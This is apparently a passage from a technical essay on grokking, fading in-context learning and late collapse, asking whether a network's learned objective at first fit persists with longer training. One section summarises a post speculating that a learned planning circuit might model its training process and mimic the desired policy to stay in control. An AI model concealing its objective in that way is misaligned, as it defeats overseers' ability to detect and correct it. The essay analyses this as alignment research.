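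The first premise is the easiest to accept. Transformers that read brackets learned quite different rules while performing equally well on ordinary sequences, and something similar happens in language models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with scarce or unreliable feedback. Models whose reward quickly levelled off wrote reasoning that didn't support their correct answers. A reward that depends only on the final answer can't distinguish such a model from one whose reasoning does support its answer. But the two models differ in how they produce answers, and may still have the same objective.

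The second premise holds in grokking experiments, which repeat a small training set thousands of times. It is doubtful in language model pretraining, where models typically train on most of the text about once and never predict it perfectly.

### What could favour one solution after both succeed

Weight decay is one candidate for the pressure in the third premise. Pope's hypothesis about general circuits offers another that doesn't need a penalty. Only one training example reinforces a circuit that stores a single answer, and updates from all the other examples tend to degrade it. A circuit that produces many correct answers is reinforced by every example it covers, so it should gradually replace the single-answer circuits. "General" here refers only to the number of training examples a circuit covers. Pope's illustration compares two attention heads that store one answer each with a single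 head that stores both, and all three heads only memorise.

Pope had not tested this, and Shah raised a problem with it. If the memorising circuits already gave the right answers a probability close to 1, the gradients would be almost zero and there would be little support to distribute. He thought most networks probably do combine small circuits into larger ones, which would explain their smooth learning curves. Grokking would then occur only on unusual tasks with no useful steps between memorising the data and learning the complete rule.

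Another commenter compared the network to a metal, whose small crystals don't merge into one even when the merged state has lower energy, because the energy barrier is too high. Someone replied that a large network can run two algorithms side by side and shift gradually from relying on one to relying on the other. The commenter pointed out that this assumes the second algorithm already exists. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the second algorithm did form during the plateau, which answers the objection for modular addition but not for more complicated tasks.

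Even if Pope is right, the hypothesis implies little about which objective a network has learned. It would make an objective that guides behaviour in many training situations more likely than a set of separate habits. But it would support dock-seeking and north-seeking equally, because either objective accounts for the robot's behaviour in every training building.

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* makes the argument about objectives directly. A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained network, or a part of one, that itself searches for actions that do well by some internal criterion. The post imagines a reinforcement learner that has memorised an elaborate optimal policy. A planning circuit could take over some of the situations if

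$$\text{complexity of the policy there} > \text{complexity of the planner} + \text{complexity of specifying the situations}.$$

If the memorised policy takes 1,000 units to describe in those situations, the planner takes 300, and specifying the situations takes 100, then switching to the planner saves 600 units without changing behaviour in training. Training selects the planner only for matching the policy, so the planner's preferences in other situations are arbitrary. According to the post, a capable planner might come to model the selection process and match the policy to stay in control.

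This argument gives a reason to expect planning but not any particular objective, because two planners of the same size with different objectives would save the same 600 units. The argument also depends on a pressure towards simplicity that continues after the policy is optimal, which is why the post assumes some regularisation.

One commenter rejected grokking as a mechanism because the set-ups that produce it differ materially from the training of large language models. The commenter thought grokking only hints at the more basic point that simple general solutions often exist but don't work until many parts of the network fit together. The post had relied on the speculation that large models grok many things at once, so the separate jumps blend into a smooth curve. Another reader asked why test error would then sometimes fall, rise and fall again. This reader suggested that training finds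 some general patterns much more easily than others, while memorised answers are all about equally hard to learn, so memorising dominates for a while in the middle.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can stop influencing updates as behaviour improves. A common method has a language model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, none is better than average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With groups of eight, this happens to 43% of groups when the model succeeds 90% of the time, 92% at a 99% success rate, and 99% at a 99.9% success rate. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found 443 newly solved prompts by step 80 of a run, and constructed failed attempts so that such prompts could contribute to updates again. Without a step like this, only occasional failures and penalties such as weight decay would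 push a successful model from one solution to another.

### Grokking in large models

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the most direct claim that grokking occurs at scale. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights that routes each input through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering.

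Different groups of texts reached a low loss at different times, and accuracy on matched groups of test questions jumped later. The routes that different texts took through the experts also became more similar after their loss levelled off. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because the whole model did not switch at once.

The jumps in accuracy are less informative than they look. The researchers sorted test questions by the checkpoint after which the model answered them consistently, and concentrated on those it got consistently right by the end. Accuracy on a group chosen this way has to jump at about that checkpoint. A low loss also isn't clear evidence of memorising when the model reads most texts once. Li and colleagues note that the loss may level off before the model has reached some of the later texts, in which case the model has already generalised in the ordinary sense.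 The change in routing is better evidence that something inside the model kept developing, but it doesn't show that one solution replaced another.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also criticize that study because its tuning makes it unclear whether the changes came from pretraining and because it has no validation split. Their own experiment is smaller but easier to interpret. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text, and tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They called a test pair exposed if the phrase containing the contrast appeared word for word in the training text.

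Muckatira and colleagues found that exposed pairs reached 80% accuracy before unexposed ones on five grammatical patterns. A sixth pattern also met the initial selection rules but showed no lag, and they excluded it from the main analysis. They compared the real split with 1,000 random splits of the same sizes, and the results suggest the five lags are unlikely to be due to chance.

However, there is another possible explanation besides memorising. Phrases that appear in web text probably contain words and constructions that are more common, which a model would learn sooner even if it never stored a whole phrase. The split also counts a phrase as exposed if it appears anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even if it first appears after the model has begun to get it right. The experiment therefore supports a delay between easier and harder examples of a rule more strongly than it supports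 a switch from memorising to the rule.

In reinforcement learning, "grokking" often means something else. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a long plateau followed by a sudden rise in the share of *training* problems that a language model solves. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theory of such jumps: while a problem is too long for the model, the reward is almost always zero and the model learns little from its rare lucky guesses, but once it succeeds noticeably often, it soon masters the problem. These jumps happen while the model is learning the training task, so they are not evidence for the switch that the premises require, which happens after the task has been learned.

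Researchers who have kept training after a network succeeds on new problems have mostly seen little further gain. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems with a seven-billion-weight model. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* treats flat reward and flat performance elsewhere as a sign that more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help. A much later change remains possible, since 20 passes are very few by the standards of grokking, but few developers would pay for the additional training needed to check.

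*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports the closest parallel to grokking. A model trained on a single problem kept improving on test problems long after its accuracy on the training problem had levelled off. This didn't happen with a larger training set. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so the late gains may come from using existing skills more reliably rather than from a new solution replacing an old one.

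### A general ability that fades

The best example of all four premises holding at once is a switch in the unwelcome direction. *In-context learning* is the ability to learn a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave small transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so a network could copy their label. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also store the labels in its weights and ignore the examples.

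To see which strategy a network was using, the researchers relabelled the classes at random as 0 or 1, so that only a network that used the examples could score above 50%. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then slowly declined, even though training accuracy was 100% and the training loss kept falling. Earlier work had found no decline in this setting because it stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

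Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. Making the networks deeper didn't reliably prevent the decline, but training on more classes slowed it, and a penalty on squared weights seemed to eliminate it. So the kind of penalty that helps a network find the rule in modular addition also helped these networks keep the more general strategy.

The fading also occurs with data other than labelled images. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar slow decline in transformers that classify points from examples. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) examined the MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained on ordinary text. Early in training, these models could infer the part of speech of a random token from its position in a sentence. Their accuracy on this test then fell as they relied more on what they had stored about particular words.

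*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model to show how a network could learn the more general strategy first and then drop it. In the model, a gate chooses between copying from the examples and using a stored answer. Copying is more accurate at first for classes the network has rarely seen. With more training data for a class, the stored answer becomes more accurate, and the gate moves towards it.

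*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the strategy that finally replaces in-context learning is a hybrid. It uses stored labels but still depends on the context, and it shares parts of its circuitry with in-context learning. In the paper's experiments, in-context learning couldn't appear quickly on its own and needed the slow growth of the strategy that later replaced it. This complicates the idea that a late component simply wipes out an earlier one. A developer who removed the replacement as it formed might prevent in-context learning from appearing at all.

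### A simple solution that gives way to a better fit

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where both solutions have exact formulas. Each input sequence contains up to 16 noisy examples of a linear rule with eight coefficients, and the network must predict the next output. The rules in training come from a fixed list of $M$. A network can assume the rule is on the list and work out which one it is, or it can use ridge regression, which allows any rule and treats moderate coefficients as more likely.

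The difference is easy to calculate with one coefficient instead of eight. Suppose the list contains only the coefficients 1 and $-1$, the noise has the variance used in the experiment (0.125), and the first example has input 1 and output 0.6. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as $0.6/1.125$, or about 0.53. The list method assigns almost all the probability to 1. It is more accurate whenever the rule is on the list, and less accurate for a new rule with a coefficient of 0.5.

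For intermediate values of $M$, the transformers first moved towards ridge regression and then turned towards the list, so their error on new rules fell and later rose again. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes during training, favouring a simple solution with a slightly worse fit early on and a complex one with a better fit later. They support this explanation with estimates of the local learning coefficient.

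The free-energy formula allows a switch in this order as the amount of data grows. If the list method had a loss lower by 0.001 and a learning coefficient higher by 50, it would have the lower free energy above about 670,000 examples. The comparison with a posterior is also more natural here than in grokking, at least if each training step draws new sequences, because longer training then supplies more data. A Bayesian would expect such a network to become more specialised as training continues, and would have no reason to expect the latest checkpoint to do best on rules outside the list.

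### Late collapse after grokking

Networks can also lose a rule they have grokked. Varma and colleagues produced this ungrokking by removing training data. But in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept the data the same and trained for longer. Their main example is a three-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images with enlarged starting weights and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

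The abstract's claim that accuracy collapses back to chance overstates the result. Chance is 10% for ten digits, and the average accuracy of the modular addition networks fell from 97% to 68%. In one addition network examined in detail, the rule hadn't vanished. The six strongest waves in the number representations were the same before and after the collapse, but with much more noise present, their share of the total strength fell from about 89% to 12%.

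With a small amount of weight decay, the MNIST network lost only a little accuracy and then stayed close to its peak. Regularisation seems to preserve the general solution here, as it did for in-context learning. The main MNIST runs had no weight decay and therefore no proper posterior, so the collapse isn't direct evidence against the long-run claim.

Prakash and Martin also propose a warning sign that needs no test data. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern but keeps the sizes of the weights, and look for eigenvalues far outside the range expected of a random matrix. They found none before the collapse and about five per matrix in the addition network afterwards. The method mainly detects a few enormous weights. A few outliers also appeared in the MNIST network with weight decay, which lost hardly any accuracy, so a developer can't tell from an outlier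 alone how much accuracy a network has lost.

### Predictions for a model stopped at a given step

Suppose objectives A and B both fit all the training data. A is three times as probable as B under the prior from random initialisation, but B has 90% of the posterior probability under the loss and weight decay that apply later. The first-fit claim predicts that 75% of runs have objective A when they first fit the training data, and predicts nothing about later steps. The long-run claim predicts that 90% of runs eventually have B, but not how many steps that takes.

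To predict what happens at a particular step, one also has to know how fast networks switch. If switches occur at random at constant rates, and the gap to the final proportions shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 100,000 steps, the share of runs with B after $t$ steps is

$$0.9 - 0.65\,e^{-t/100{,}000}.$$

The same assumptions show how well a check at first fit predicts the model at the stopping point.

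| Steps after first fit | Runs with B | Chance that a run with A at first fit has A now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 66% | 43% |
| 500,000 | 90% | 11% |

Both claims could be true in every row. A developer can mostly trust the early check if they stop after 10,000 steps, but not if they stop after 500,000. If B instead grows steadily inside each network, as the rule does in modular addition, most runs with A would switch at about the same step, and the early check would go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

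Even this calculation relies on assumptions we can't make for a large language model. Pretraining never reaches a perfect fit, so the first-fit claim in its usual form doesn't apply, and nobody knows how close the final checkpoint is to a long-run distribution.

A developer could measure how quickly the network switches objectives by copying the stopped model, continuing to train the copies with different random batches, and testing them in situations where the objectives would lead to different behaviour. If none of 20 copies changed within 100,000 steps, and switches occur at a constant rate, a switch would probably take more than about 670,000 steps on average. This estimate depends on the rate being constant. Copies of Nanda and colleagues' network made early in the plateau could have passed a similar test for thousands of epochs and then all switched.
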